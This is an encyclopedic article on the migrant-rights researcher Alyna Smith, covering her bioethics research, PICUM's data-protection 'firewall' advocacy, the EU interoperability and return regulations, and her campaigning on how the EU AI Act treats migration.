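# Alyna Smith: career and work on the rights of undocumented migrants

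## Education, early research and career

Alyna Smith is a Brussels-based researcher and advocate who works on migration, technology and justice. She worked for years at the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM), a network of civil society organisations that defends the rights of people living in Europe without a valid residence permit. She was an advocacy officer and later deputy director there, and left around the end of 2024. She is now a researcher at Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, a group that tries to influence European Union law and policy. She also sits on the boards of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom.

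An undocumented migrant is a person who lives in a country without a valid residence permit. Officials and lawyers also use the term "person with irregular status". Some undocumented migrants cross a border without permission. Others stay after their visa runs out, lose a permit that depended on a job or a marriage, or stay after the authorities refuse their asylum claim. Many have a passport and a birth certificate but no permission to stay.

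Smith reached this field by way of biology, bioethics and law.

### Toronto

She has three degrees from the University of Toronto, according to The Org's *Alyna Smith*, a profile on a commercial website: a Bachelor of Science in human biology and philosophy, a Master of Arts in philosophy, and a J.D. (juris doctor), the professional degree that most Canadian law schools award. The Org gives no years and is the only source for the exact titles. Organisations close to her have published accounts that agree in outline. EDRi's *Board*, for instance, describes her background as the life sciences, philosophy and law.

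Her earliest known post was as a research assistant at the university's Joint Centre for Bioethics. Its director was Peter Singer, a Canadian physician (not the Australian philosopher of the same name). He and Abdallah Daar, a professor of surgery and public health, were studying what genomics could do for health in poor countries. Genomics is the study of an organism's complete set of genes. In the early 2000s, most genomics research served the needs of rich countries.

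Smith was the fourth of six authors on a 2002 study of this question in *Nature Genetics*. The team asked 28 scientists, about half of them working in developing countries, which biotechnologies could do most for health in those countries within five to ten years. It combined their answers into one list using the Delphi method, in which experts respond individually over several rounds and reconsider their views after learning what the others said. The scientists also had to explain their choices. They considered how much a technology would improve health, whether poor health systems could afford and use it, how heavy a burden of disease it addressed, and whether it could be ready in time. They also favoured technologies that would produce new knowledge or indirect benefits such as a cleaner environment.

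Cheap, simple molecular tests for infectious diseases ranked first. These tests detect traces of a pathogen, such as its DNA or proteins, in a patient's blood or tissue. One existing example was an HIV test for infants that used blood dried on filter paper, which tolerates heat and keeps for months. Genetically engineered vaccines ranked second, and better ways of delivering drugs and vaccines, ideally without needles or refrigeration, ranked third.

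All but one of the panel members had put at least one of these technologies among their own top three. That is a fairly loose test of agreement, since two people could pass it without sharing a choice. The ranking also reflects only expert opinion. The team deliberately asked scientists, because it believed they knew the current research best, and did not hear from health ministries or patients. The team called on the World Health Organization (WHO) to assess the cost-effectiveness of the leading candidates, and cautioned against neglecting measures that already worked, such as condoms, sanitation and health education.

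The list resurfaced in a later report for the UN Millennium Project, which advised on the development goals that world leaders had set for 2015. Innovations Report's *How 10 top new technologies will help world reach globally-agreed goals*, a press release on that report, has all ten entries in a slightly different order. Besides the top three of 2002, they are:

- microorganisms that clean up polluted water;
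- microbicides that women can use to protect themselves against sexually transmitted disease;
- computer analysis of biological data to find targets for drugs;
- crops with added nutrients;
- the sequencing of pathogens' genomes;
- cheaper engineered medicines such as insulin;
- combinatorial chemistry, a way of producing large numbers of candidate drugs at once.

Singer, Daar and three other co-authors of the UN report appear in the press release. Smith does not.

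Her part in the second Toronto paper is much clearer, because she was its first author and drafted the manuscript. *Harnessing genomics to improve health in Africa* (Smith, Mugabe and colleagues, 2005) describes a course on genomics and public health policy that ran in Nairobi from 4 to 8 March 2002. The Joint Centre for Bioethics organised it with the African Centre for Technology Studies, which the second author, John Mugabe, then directed. Singer and Daar had conceived the course, and all four authors took part.

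Thirty people from ten African countries attended, including scientists, civil servants, journalists, a lawyer and staff of non-governmental organisations. The organisers paid for their travel, hotels and meals so that cost would not keep anyone away. The course required no scientific training. It started with the basics of genomics, then covered national innovation systems, business models, patents, international conventions and ethics. The organisers set aside at least 45 minutes for discussion after each session. Participants also worked in four mixed teams through the week, and on the last day each team presented its answer to the question of how to harness genomics to improve health in Africa.

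The participants made seven recommendations. They wanted a regional network to continue the discussion and politicians to champion the subject. They proposed putting the subject on the political agenda through the New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD), a programme African leaders had adopted the year before. They asked for a survey of the continent's research capacity and a study of how China, India, Cuba and Brazil had built up theirs. They also called for seven regional research centres and lasting sources of money, such as a fund to which African governments would contribute.

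Smith and colleagues acknowledged that only three of the thirty participants in Nairobi were women and none came from industry, even though the organisers had tried to assemble a balanced group. Later courses in India, Oman and Venezuela included more women and people from industry, yet produced much the same recommendations. This could mean that the gaps in Nairobi did little harm, although the recommendations may be similar partly because the later courses followed the Nairobi model and covered similar themes.

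According to the paper, the participants founded an African Genome Policy Forum before they went home, and within two weeks it had a website and an online discussion board. After some early activity, members stopped posting. The organisers sent them a short survey to find out why, but very few answered. Those who did said that hardly anyone outside some well-equipped universities and private institutions had regular internet access. Some said that a general interest in genomics could not compete with their other duties, and that the group needed a concrete project and a visible leader of its own.

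The organisers then replaced the board with an email list, since more members had email, and appointed a temporary moderator. Activity picked up, and the list was still running more than two years later, though members used it irregularly and mostly to pass on information. The partial recovery suggests that access was only one of the obstacles. At the Indian course in January 2003, the organisers asked about technical needs and the participants nominated moderators before the course ended. Smith and her colleagues concluded that a network does not sustain itself. Smith has spent much of her later career working in and for networks.

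### The World Health Organization and the law

The Org lists three undated posts between the bioethics centre and PICUM: technical officer at the WHO, judicial clerk at the Federal Court of Canada, and associate at the law firm White & Case. Smith's affiliation in the paper of January 2005 was still the Joint Centre for Bioethics. A biography from her time as deputy director of PICUM, in an earlier version of Lighthouse Reports' *Supervisory Board*, credits her with more than a decade of advocacy for migrant justice, so she must have begun that work by about 2014. So the two legal posts probably fall between 2005 and about 2014. The WHO post could be earlier, since people do not always update their affiliation on a paper.

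A technical officer at the WHO works on the substance of a health programme rather than its administration. The Org does not name the programme. The Toronto centre had run its courses in Oman and Venezuela jointly with WHO regional offices, so Smith's research group already had ties to the WHO, but whether these led to her job is unknown.

Judicial clerks are usually recent law graduates who work for a judge, often for about a year. They read the parties' written arguments before a hearing, research points of law, write memoranda and help check draft judgments. Many Federal Court cases concern immigration, because the court reviews federal decisions on visas, refugee claims and deportation. A clerk there would be likely to work on immigration, which later became Smith's field, but The Org does not list the cases she handled.

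White & Case is an international commercial law firm with its headquarters in New York, and an associate is a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner. Large firms generally expect their associates to qualify to practise, so Smith may well have done so. However, a J.D. alone is not enough to practise in Canada, where the law society of each province or territory sets further requirements, normally including a period of supervised work. Neither The Org nor the biographies published by EDRi, Equinox and Lighthouse Reports mention her admission to any bar, so it is safer to describe her as trained in law than as a lawyer.

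### PICUM

Organisations that worked directly with undocumented people founded PICUM in 2001. The network had 167 member organisations in 35 countries at the time of European AI Fund's *Interview with Alyna Smith, PICUM*, and PICUM's *Who we are* now gives 155. The members do much of the day-to-day work with migrants. For example, FAIRWORK Belgium informs workers with precarious residence status of their rights and helps them enforce those rights, and the Association for Integration and Migration in Czechia offers free legal, social and psychological counselling. PICUM's twelve-person secretariat does research and presents the network's positions to policymakers, from local councils to international bodies. PICUM gets its funding from private foundations, international organisations and membership fees.

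When the European AI Fund asked Smith why the debate on AI needed an organisation like hers, she said PICUM was the only European network focused exclusively on undocumented migrants. Many other organisations in Brussels deal with refugees and asylum, and some of their work touches on undocumented people. PICUM is particularly concerned with people who may have lived and worked in Europe for years without any permit.

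As an advocacy officer at PICUM, Smith covered access to justice and health care, according to The Org. She also took on digital rights, a subject that grew out of PICUM's campaign for a "firewall" to stop clinics, police and other services from passing people's data to immigration authorities. PICUM has since reorganised these policy areas, and Louise Bonneau, who joined in January 2023, now covers access to justice, racial equality and health.

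Smith became deputy director between April 2021 and early July 2022, but no public biography gives the exact date. In the European AI Fund interview, she was still an advocacy officer and discussed the EU's proposed regulation on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission published in April 2021. An archived copy of EDRi's *Board* from 3 July 2022 lists her as deputy director.

According to The Org, her new post as deputy director made her responsible for governance, fundraising and human resources. She also continued to work on policy. The archived EDRi biography describes her as PICUM's focal point on data protection and digital rights, responsible for developing its analysis and leading its dealings with partners in that area. This combination of roles is not surprising in a secretariat of about a dozen people.

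Smith left PICUM in December 2024, according to The Org. PICUM has not published a date, but its staff list shows that the current deputy director, Anaïs Faure Atger, joined in November 2024, which would have left a few weeks for a handover. This evidence is only suggestive, because PICUM does not specify that Faure Atger joined as deputy director. Smith has certainly left, since both EDRi and Lighthouse Reports now describe her PICUM post as a former one.

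### Equinox, EDRi and Lighthouse Reports

Smith now works for Equinox, a smaller and more openly political organisation. On its *About us* page, Equinox describes itself as a "people of colour-led initiative" that works with racial and social justice groups to change EU law and policy. It wants to move the debate on racism beyond individual acts of hatred to legislation and institutions.

Smith's employer, Equinox, gives her title as researcher for the Tech Infrastructure Coalition, a joint project with The Institute for Technology in the Public Interest, while EDRi calls her "Research Lead". The coalition studies computational infrastructure and its effects on society, especially where it deepens inequality or contributes to militarism. Smith does both research and coalition-building. According to Equinox, the project is meant to fill gaps in how civil society and policymakers think about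 AI and digitalisation. Her starting date is not public, but she presumably started between leaving PICUM and April 2026, when EDRi listed her in the post.

EDRi brings together more than 60 organisations that defend digital rights, including Privacy International, Germany's Chaos Computer Club and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Its members elected Smith to the board in 2022 (EDRi, 2023) and re-elected her in Paris in May 2025. Board members may serve at most two three-year terms, so she will have to step down in 2028. They sit as individuals and do not represent their employers. Neither PICUM nor Equinox was an EDRi member in 2024 or 2025, but the rules also allow members to nominate suitable people from outside the membership.

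EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Smith as vice-president as of April 2026, and Lighthouse Reports also gives her that title. EDRi's own board page shows no title for her, but the only office it shows is that of the president, Andrej Petrovski, and it omits the treasurer's as well. At the General Assembly in Warsaw later that year, the members re-elected Petrovski and the treasurer, Isabela Fernandes. Homo Digitalis, a Greek member organisation that attended, reported no change in the vice-presidency.

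The date she took the office is less clear. Thomas Lohninger, an Austrian digital rights campaigner, was vice-president in July 2022 and stepped down in summer 2024, according to EDRi (2025). Smith most likely succeeded him then or later.

The board is legally responsible for managing EDRi. The executive director, Claire Fernandez, left in June 2025, and Amber Sinha took over in December. Three senior staff members ran the organisation in between, with Petrovski and Smith closely involved.

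Smith has been on the supervisory board of Lighthouse Reports since 2022, according to The Org. Lighthouse Reports is a journalistic organisation based in the Netherlands that runs investigations jointly with established newspapers and broadcasters. Migration and surveillance are among its regular subjects. The supervisory board of a Dutch non-profit oversees the management but does not run the daily work. Lighthouse Reports' *Supervisory Board* now describes Smith first as a researcher and advocate, and mentions PICUM as her previous post.

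## Work at PICUM on health care, justice, labour and data protection

As an advocacy officer, Smith covered health care and access to justice. In both areas, undocumented people may have a legal right to see a doctor or report an assault and still stay away, because the visit could lead to deportation. If a hospital clerk or police officer passes on their name and address, the immigration authorities can then find them, order them to leave and detain them.

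PICUM uses the term "reporting obligations" for laws and policies that require irregular migrants to be reported to the police or immigration authorities. According to PICUM's *Reporting obligations and 'firewalls'*, nobody has mapped these obligations for the whole of Europe, but the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights studied labour inspectorates in 25 member states in 2021. In 20 of those states, inspectorates report irregular migrants to these authorities because of a law, an internal rule or established practice. People with a permit can also be afraid to complain. Many migrant workers hold permits that depend on their employer, so if they complain, they may lose their job and then their right to stay.

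It is harder to establish how many people avoid services because they fear deportation. The main figures in PICUM's *Data Protection and the "Firewall"*, a 2020 briefing on health care, come from clinics that Médecins du Monde ran in seven European countries, where 55% of patients were undocumented and 92% lived below the poverty line. The ordinary health system had already failed these patients, and the figures do not separate fear of deportation from cost or lack of entitlement. A more relevant example comes from the UK, where the government in 2018 suspended an arrangement for passing patient data from the National Health Service to the Home Office, after MPs, doctors' groups and charities warned that it deterred patients and had led to deaths.

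### The firewall

A firewall is a legal, technical and organisational separation between public services and immigration enforcement. The authorities may still look for people without permits and deport them, but they may not use clinics, police complaints or labour inspections to do so.

Suppose a roofer without a residence permit falls at work and breaks his wrist. When he asks for the two months' wages his employer owes him, the employer hits him and threatens to report him. He now has reason to go to a clinic, a police station and the labour inspectorate.

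A clinic treating an undocumented man's broken bone needs his name, a description of the injury and someone to pay the bill. In Germany, an emergency department would probably treat the break. For planned treatment afterwards, he would need the social welfare office to cover the cost, and section 87 of the German Residence Act obliges that office to report him to the immigration authorities. PICUM concludes that undocumented people in Germany can in effect use only emergency care, although the law entitles them to somewhat more. With a firewall, the welfare office could use his details only to pay the bill.

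If an undocumented roofer tells the police that his employer assaulted him, an officer may check his name and find that he has no permit. Without a firewall between the police and immigration authorities, his complaint may start a case against him as well as one against his employer, and the state may deport its main witness. The Netherlands has had a national "free in, free out" policy since 2015, which lets undocumented people report abuse to the police and leave again. Spain protects undocumented people who report gender-based violence, but that rule would not help the roofer.

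A labour inspector needs to know what hours an undocumented worker worked, what he was paid and whether the roof he worked on was safe, none of which depends on his residence status. If the inspector reports him to the immigration authorities, he may be gone before he can recover his wages, and the employer keeps the money. France has partly separated labour inspection from immigration enforcement. Many French inspectors resisted sharing information for immigration enforcement, and the International Labour Organization criticised their joint operations with immigration authorities as a threat to their independence. The government then set up specialised sections for irregular work, which left most inspectors free to concentrate on workers' rights.

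A firewall around the clinic alone would not be enough for the roofer. In 2026, the Swedish parliament adopted a government proposal that obliges six agencies to report undocumented people to the police. Health services, schools and social services are exempt, so in Sweden he could still see a doctor. But the six include the Enforcement Agency, which collects unpaid debts and would have to report him if he asked it to recover his wages.

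Under the firewall, officials may know where an undocumented person is and be unable to act on it, which is an obvious drawback for a government that wants more deportations. It is less clear how much a reporting duty helps enforcement in practice, since people who know about the duty avoid the offices that have it. Employers can exploit their silence. According to PICUM's *Submission to the Secretary Generals report on the Human Rights of Migrants* (2023), insecure status gives employers and abusive partners a means of control, because the state appears to put a person's papers ahead of decent work and safety.

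PICUM makes that argument as an organisation. In her European AI Fund interview, Smith listed rights at work among PICUM's subjects and said that it wanted to look at how AI in employment affects undocumented people.

### The GDPR and the 2020 briefings

The firewall campaign led PICUM to data protection law. Smith said in the same interview that, before the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), PICUM had begun to ask how such law could strengthen social rights. Many of its members needed to be persuaded that data protection was relevant to their work. PICUM's *Digital technology policing and migration* (2022) opens by acknowledging that the link may not be immediately clear to groups that work with migrants every day and face more pressing problems.

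PICUM set out the legal argument in two short briefings in 2020, the one on health care and *Data Protection and the Firewall*, which is about victims who want to report a crime. Neither names an author or credits Smith. She probably had some part in them, since they combine the fields she was covering at the time, but they are evidence of PICUM's position and not of her own writing. Both contain a small error in the date the EU adopted the GDPR, given as 25 May 2018. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it began to apply on 25 May 2018.

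The argument starts from the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose, and may not later use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. The roofer gives the clinic his address so that it can treat him. Sending the address to the immigration police serves a different purpose and may do him great harm, so PICUM considers the transfer generally incompatible with the original purpose. A related principle, data minimisation, limits what the clinic may ask. The clinic seldom needs to know a patient's residence status, except perhaps to claim back the cost of treatment, and then it may use the information only for that.

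His X-ray and diagnosis have further protection because the GDPR treats health data as a special category, like data on ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies. Exceptions include medical treatment, explicit consent and reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. An immigration authority that wanted the diagnosis would need its own exception.

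But the GDPR also lets states restrict these rights. A restriction must have a clear basis in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate for an aim such as national security, the prosecution of crime or another important public interest. If a hospital clerk calls the immigration office on his own initiative, no such law authorises the call, and the GDPR is a strong defence. In Germany, however, the law requires the welfare office to report, so the dispute is about whether that law is necessary and proportionate. PICUM sees "a strong case" that immigration enforcement which interferes with essential services would fail this test, but stops short of saying that the GDPR forbids it.

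In 2021, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German group that brings strategic lawsuits, and more than 30 other organisations complained to the European Commission that the reporting duty breached EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. They renewed the complaint in 2024. The German government promised in 2021 to remove the duty, but PICUM reports little progress.

The law protects undocumented people even less when they go to the police, and PICUM's wording reflects this. In its health briefing, PICUM says that the GDPR in most cases forbids service providers to share data for immigration enforcement, but in its briefing on crime victims it says only that the GDPR "arguably restricts" such sharing. An important reason for caution, which the second briefing omits, is that a separate EU law, the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, applies instead of the GDPR when the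 police handle data to investigate crime. The directive also limits the reuse of data for other purposes, but allows it where EU or national law authorises it. The second briefing also wrongly lists residence status among the data that the GDPR treats as sensitive.

For victims, PICUM therefore also relies on the 2012 Victims' Directive, which gives victims of crime minimum rights to information, support and protection. Member states must apply it without discrimination, including on the ground of residence status. PICUM interprets this rule as requiring the firewall, which is reasonable because a right to report a crime is little use to someone whom the police will then detain. But the directive does not expressly ban passing a victim's data to the immigration authorities, and a government can reply that it treats the complaint equally and enforces immigration law separately.

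### The interoperability regulations

In May 2019, a year after the GDPR began to apply, the EU adopted two regulations that connect its databases on foreigners. Lanneau (2025), in *Data Protection Handbook on Asylum and Migration in Europe*, describes what each database is for:

- The Schengen Information System shares data between national and EU authorities for policing, border control and immigration enforcement.
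- The Visa Information System holds data on people who apply for visas.
- Eurodac holds fingerprints, photographs and other data on asylum seekers and irregular migrants.
- The Entry/Exit System records when and where non-EU citizens enter and leave.
- The European Travel Information and Authorisation System stores applications for permission to travel from people who do not need a visa.
- ECRIS-TCN shows whether a non-EU citizen has a criminal record in another member state.

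The regulations add four tools. A search portal sends one query to several databases at once. A biometric matching service compares fingerprints and facial images across them. A Common Identity Repository brings together the names, dates of birth, travel document details and biometric data from all the databases above except the Schengen Information System. A multiple-identity detector looks for one person recorded under different names, or different people who appear to share an identity.

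At the border, a guard can scan a passport and fingerprints and search every database they are authorised to use in one step. If the fingerprints match those of someone with another name, the system flags the link and an official has to check it. Inside the EU, police officers can search the repository for identity data if national law allows it and they cannot establish who someone is, for instance because the person has no travel document. When investigating terrorism or another serious crime, police can also use the repository to find out which database has a file on the person, but they must then apply for access under that database's own rules.

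Suppose the roofer gave his fingerprints at a consulate to get a visa to Europe. Years later, a police officer stops him when he has no passport with him. The officer takes his fingerprints, matches them to the ones he gave for the visa, and finds his name in the repository. The officer can then search the Schengen Information System for an order to leave.

The EU justifies this as a way to prevent identity fraud, improve security and reduce irregular migration. When the databases were separate, a person could apply for a visa under one name and for asylum under another, and an official who searched only one database would not notice. Border guards had to make several searches and could miss a warning in a system they had not checked. The detector is also meant to help honest travellers whom officials mistake for somebody else.

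Smith told the European AI Fund that the regulations were "trampling on key principles of data protection". In her view, they also reinforced false and discriminatory assumptions by treating irregular migration and serious crime as parts of one problem. She argued that merging immigration control with security makes it easier for policymakers to exempt migrants from rights that apply to everyone else, and makes those exemptions harder to fight.

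Her objection on data protection is easiest to understand through purpose limitation. Consulates collect fingerprints to decide on visas, and asylum authorities collect them mainly to determine which country should handle a claim. The regulations let police and border guards use both sets for the same purpose. In *Data Protection, Immigration Enforcement and Fundamental Rights*, a 2019 report that both PICUM briefings cite, the civil liberties group Statewatch questioned whether the project was necessary and proportionate and found that it lacked safeguards for undocumented people. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, has more mildly criticised how the authorities handle asylum seekers' data in general. "We are forgetting for which reasons we were collecting the data," he said, according to Biometric Update's *EU data protection supervisor warns on migrant privacy rights*.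 He accepted that states and border officials may need such data for security.

"Trampling" is a political judgement, and the EU can answer that it wrote the new purposes into law, with conditions on who may search and why. The dispute then returns to necessity and proportionality. Fraud by some applicants justifies some cross-checking, but it is a weaker reason to let the police identify anyone in the repository during an ordinary stop.

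The connected databases do not contain hospital records, so they do not weaken a firewall between a clinic and immigration authorities. They matter more at the police station, where a routine identity check on a victim could also reveal an order to leave the country. In that case, the firewall has to control what the officer may do with that information.

### The return regulation

On 11 March 2025, about three months after Smith reportedly left PICUM, the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2008 Return Directive, the EU's main law on deportation. Governments wanted faster and more frequent returns. Jim O'Callaghan, the Irish minister for justice and migration, said that around two in three people whom member states order to leave do not go (*EU fast-tracks return rules amid sharp rise in migration expulsions*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

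In October 2025, PICUM and Médecins du Monde published *Unprotected*, which asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal. They objected that it let states exchange data on people's health and medical needs, and send some of it outside the EU, without sufficient safeguards. They argued that this breached the GDPR and medical confidentiality, and that the rules on consent were patchy. They also pointed out that more data would not make deportation possible where statelessness, illness or the risk of torture prevents it. The paper cites the 2020 health briefing, so the argument from Smith's time was still in use, but PICUM's spokesperson was now Louise Bonneau. In its press release, PICUM added that national authorities and Frontex, the EU's border agency, would decide whether to transfer data, with no mention of independent doctors, data protection authorities or judges.

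The health data rules largely survived the negotiations. In the text that Parliament adopted, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), a member state must answer another's request for information within two weeks. The answer may cover a person's vulnerability, health and medical needs, and the authorities may use it only for return, readmission and reintegration assistance. Different conditions apply to transfers outside the EU:

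| Data | Possible recipients | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Medical assistance needed during the return journey | Foreign authorities, medical providers and others involved in the return | Not required |
| Health and medical needs, for reintegration assistance | Organisations that provide the assistance | Required |

For the journey, the authority must also check that the transfer does not risk exposing the person to serious harm in the receiving country. All transfers must comply with the GDPR, and the authority must keep a record that the data protection supervisor can ask to see.

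Some sharing of health data is medically justified. For example, a doctor on a deportation flight needs to know if a passenger has diabetes. PICUM's complaint about oversight is harder to answer, because the authority that wants to deport someone also judges whether the transfer is safe, and the supervisor may see the record only afterwards. The regulation governs what authorities may do with the health data they hold, but does not order clinics to report patients. Whether a clinic's records reach the authorities would still depend on a national firewall.

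The negotiators deleted the Commission's proposed article on detecting people who were staying illegally, which PICUM said would encourage racial profiling, but they added other powers. National authorities may search homes and other relevant premises with judicial or administrative authorisation, and may search and seize electronic devices, according to the European Parliament's *Common system for the return of third-country nationals staying illegally* (2026).

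The regulation also allows longer detention. The European Council on Refugees and Exiles (ECRE), a network of refugee organisations, calculates in *European Parliament approval of the Return Regulation* that a member state may hold someone for up to 30 months, compared with 18 under the old directive. A new period can begin if the person moves to another member state. PICUM has opposed the expansion of detention throughout. After an earlier vote in March 2026, Silvia Carta, one of its advocacy officers, warned of "mass detention, family separation, and deportations" in PICUM's *A child's right to family life*.

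Parliament approved the agreed text on 17 June 2026 by 418 votes to 218, with 30 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 1 October. Regulation 2026/2280 came into force on 16 October, as Castellaneta (2026) reported in *The Return Regulation comes into force today*. Rules on "return hubs", centres outside the EU to which states can send people, applied immediately. The rules on sharing health data will apply from October 2027.

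## Public positions on AI in migration control

Between 2021 and 2024, Smith spoke and wrote about what the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, would mean for migrants. Most of her argument is in three texts. The earliest is her interview with the European AI Fund. In April 2023, she and Sarah Chander, then a senior policy adviser at EDRi, wrote an opinion article for Euronews, Chander and Smith's *As AI Act vote nears*. PICUM's *AI Act*, a press release from the following month, contains three statements by her and followed votes on the law by two European Parliament committees. Some of her examples come from an earlier blog post that she signed alone, Smith's *Digital Criminalisation* (2022).

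### Her argument

Smith told the European AI Fund that tools that assess an asylum seeker's dialect or a visa applicant's "risk" entrench discriminatory assumptions about nationality, race, ethnicity, gender and age. The results look objective because a computer produces them, so officials rely on them too much.

Her 2022 post describes a tool of each kind. When an asylum seeker in Germany has no valid identity document, the asylum office can record them describing a picture in their mother tongue and use software to evaluate their dialect. The result may count against someone who moved as a child or whose parents came from another region. In the UK, the Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications into three streams. Two campaign groups challenged it in court, arguing that it rated applicants of some nationalities as riskier and that the Home Office refused them far more often.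 The Home Secretary announced in August 2020 that the government would stop using the algorithm, so no court ruled on whether it was discriminatory.

Smith also objects to software that forecasts where migrants will travel. In April 2023, Chander and Smith warned of "a real danger" that authorities would use such forecasts for push-backs, in which border guards force people back across a border without letting them apply for asylum. A month later, Smith said that forecasting tools often relied on unreliable data and were "often used to enable operations to push people back". She called for a ban on any that could be used this way.

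The same press release, published jointly by the Border Violence Monitoring Network and PICUM, gives figures on drones. The network had collected 38 testimonies since 2018, covering 1,076 people, that mention a drone before an illegal push-back. These testimonies are evidence of surveillance, but they do not show that anyone used a forecast to decide where to send the drone. They fit Smith's warning in April better than her claim in May.

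Inside Europe, her main concern is policing. According to Chander and Smith, police in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden can fingerprint people they stop on the street to check their immigration status, and Greece planned to give officers devices that scan faces. Because authorities often treat skin colour as a sign of immigration status, Chander and Smith expected such devices to lead to more stops of people of colour, including citizens. They wanted the law to class the devices as high-risk but did not ask for a ban.

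Smith's fourth complaint was that the Commission's proposal exempted AI in the EU's own migration databases, the ones that the interoperability regulations connect.

Smith told the European AI Fund that the problems of AI in migration cannot be separated from migration policy, which in her view reinforces global inequalities of race, ethnicity, gender and class. In her 2022 post, she criticised the proposed Act for offering mostly technical fixes, arguing that the fundamental problem was the harmful agenda the technology served. Chander and Smith accepted that the Act "will not fix Europe's deeply flawed migration policies" but thought it could prevent further harm. They described the EU's lower standard of protection for migrants as racism.

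### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The Act bans a short list of uses in Article 5 and allows a longer list of high-risk uses under certain conditions. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system, and people can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision that significantly affects them. Most other uses carry few or no duties.

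The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists four high-risk uses in migration, asylum and border control:

- polygraphs and similar tools;
- assessing whether a person poses a security, health or irregular migration risk;
- helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence;
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when verifying travel documents.

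The annex covers these uses only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law. Listing lie detectors as high-risk therefore does not authorise a border agency to use them.

Dialect tests appear to belong under the third use, because they help officials judge an asylum claim, but legal opinion is less settled. In *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Evelien Brouwer places language recognition in that category but later includes dialect recognition among the tools that the Act does not class as high-risk. The European Commission has since consulted on where the boundaries lie in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

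### The four bans

PICUM campaigned for stricter rules through #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition that grew out of a working group on AI and migration. The coalition launched its website on 9 February 2023, according to Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move*. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, led the coalition with EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. The four had drafted a joint statement, signed by more than 160 organisations and reproduced in Statewatch's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*. Smith later helped steer the coalition, but its statements are collective, not her own writing.

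The joint statement called for four bans. The table compares them with the text that the parliamentary committees approved on 11 May 2023 and with the law adopted in 2024. The committees' text became the basis of Parliament's negotiating position in June 2023.

| Ban sought | Parliament's text, 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting used to stop migration | High-risk | Neither banned nor listed as high-risk |
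| Individual risk profiling | Partly banned, under a ban on predictive policing | High-risk; a ban covers only some predictions of crime |
| Emotion recognition and lie detection | Banned, including at borders | High-risk at borders |
| Remote biometric identification at borders | No specific ban for borders | High-risk; a ban covers some live police use in public places |

The coalition secured neither the ban on forecasting nor Parliament's compromise. Brouwer questions the omission. Frontex has explored forecasting to support its operations, and the EU's asylum agency has used machine learning to study what displaces people. Brouwer acknowledges that identifying trends from public information seems less intrusive than judging an individual, but points to risks to privacy and free expression that the EU's data protection supervisor found in the asylum agency's social media monitoring. The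 Commission can still add forecasting to the high-risk list.

The ban would have been hard to enforce because it depended on how an authority used the forecast. If software predicts that 2,000 people will reach an island next month, a government can send beds, patrol boats or both. Parliament's version would have required safeguards however the government used the forecast.

The final law bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Brouwer notes that the ban could matter when a consulate refuses a visa on security grounds. It does not cover predictions that a visitor will overstay a visa, which the Act allows as a high-risk use.

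The AI Act also does not cover risk scoring that involves no AI, although simple rules written by officials can discriminate by nationality just as a trained model can. The EU's travel authorisation system compares applicants with risk indicators and sends any match to an official. Brouwer wrote in 2024 that this did not yet involve AI, although the agency that runs the databases had suggested using machine learning to find suspicious applications.

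The coalition's clearest defeat was on lie detection. The final law bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions, but not at borders. Border agencies are interested in the technology. In an EU-funded pilot called iBorderCtrl, an animated border guard interviewed travellers while software analysed their facial movements for signs of lying and gave them a risk score. According to Brouwer, the EU's data protection authorities called for a complete ban on AI lie detectors, and experts have described them as pseudoscience. If facial movements do not reveal lies, documentation and human oversight cannot make the score meaningful. The case for a ban is strong even for someone who wants strict border control.

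Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. The Act bans its live use by law enforcement in public places, with exceptions such as searching for trafficking victims or suspects in serious crimes. The ban has little effect at a border crossing because the Act defines law enforcement as work against crime, and its recitals exclude border control areas from publicly accessible spaces.

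The coalition overstated its case after the vote. EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, the coalition's statement on the final law, says the high-risk list leaves out biometric identification systems and fingerprint scanners. But Annex III names remote biometric identification, and its entry on identifying people in migration control appears to cover an AI-based scanner that police use to check someone's residence status. Smith had wanted that safeguard and seems largely to have got it. The coalition also wrote that the Act's bans do not extend to migration, but Brouwer finds four that may apply there, including the ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV.

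In their article, Chander and Smith had asked for only two of the four bans, those on discriminatory profiling and on forecasting used for push-backs. EDRi's post on the campaign's launch, *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2023), named the same two. Neither ban became law in the form they wanted.

### Databases and deadlines

Smith correctly complained that the proposal exempted the EU's databases. Parliament then voted to include them after a four-year grace period, and she worried that legislators might use the delay to weaken the safeguards. The final EU AI Act also includes them after a delay. Article 111 requires AI components of these databases that are in use before 2 August 2027 to comply by 31 December 2030.

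Article 111 explicitly excludes the bans from the delay, and they took effect on 2 February 2025. This contradicts Brouwer's statement that the ban on live facial recognition will apply to police use of the databases only from 2031.

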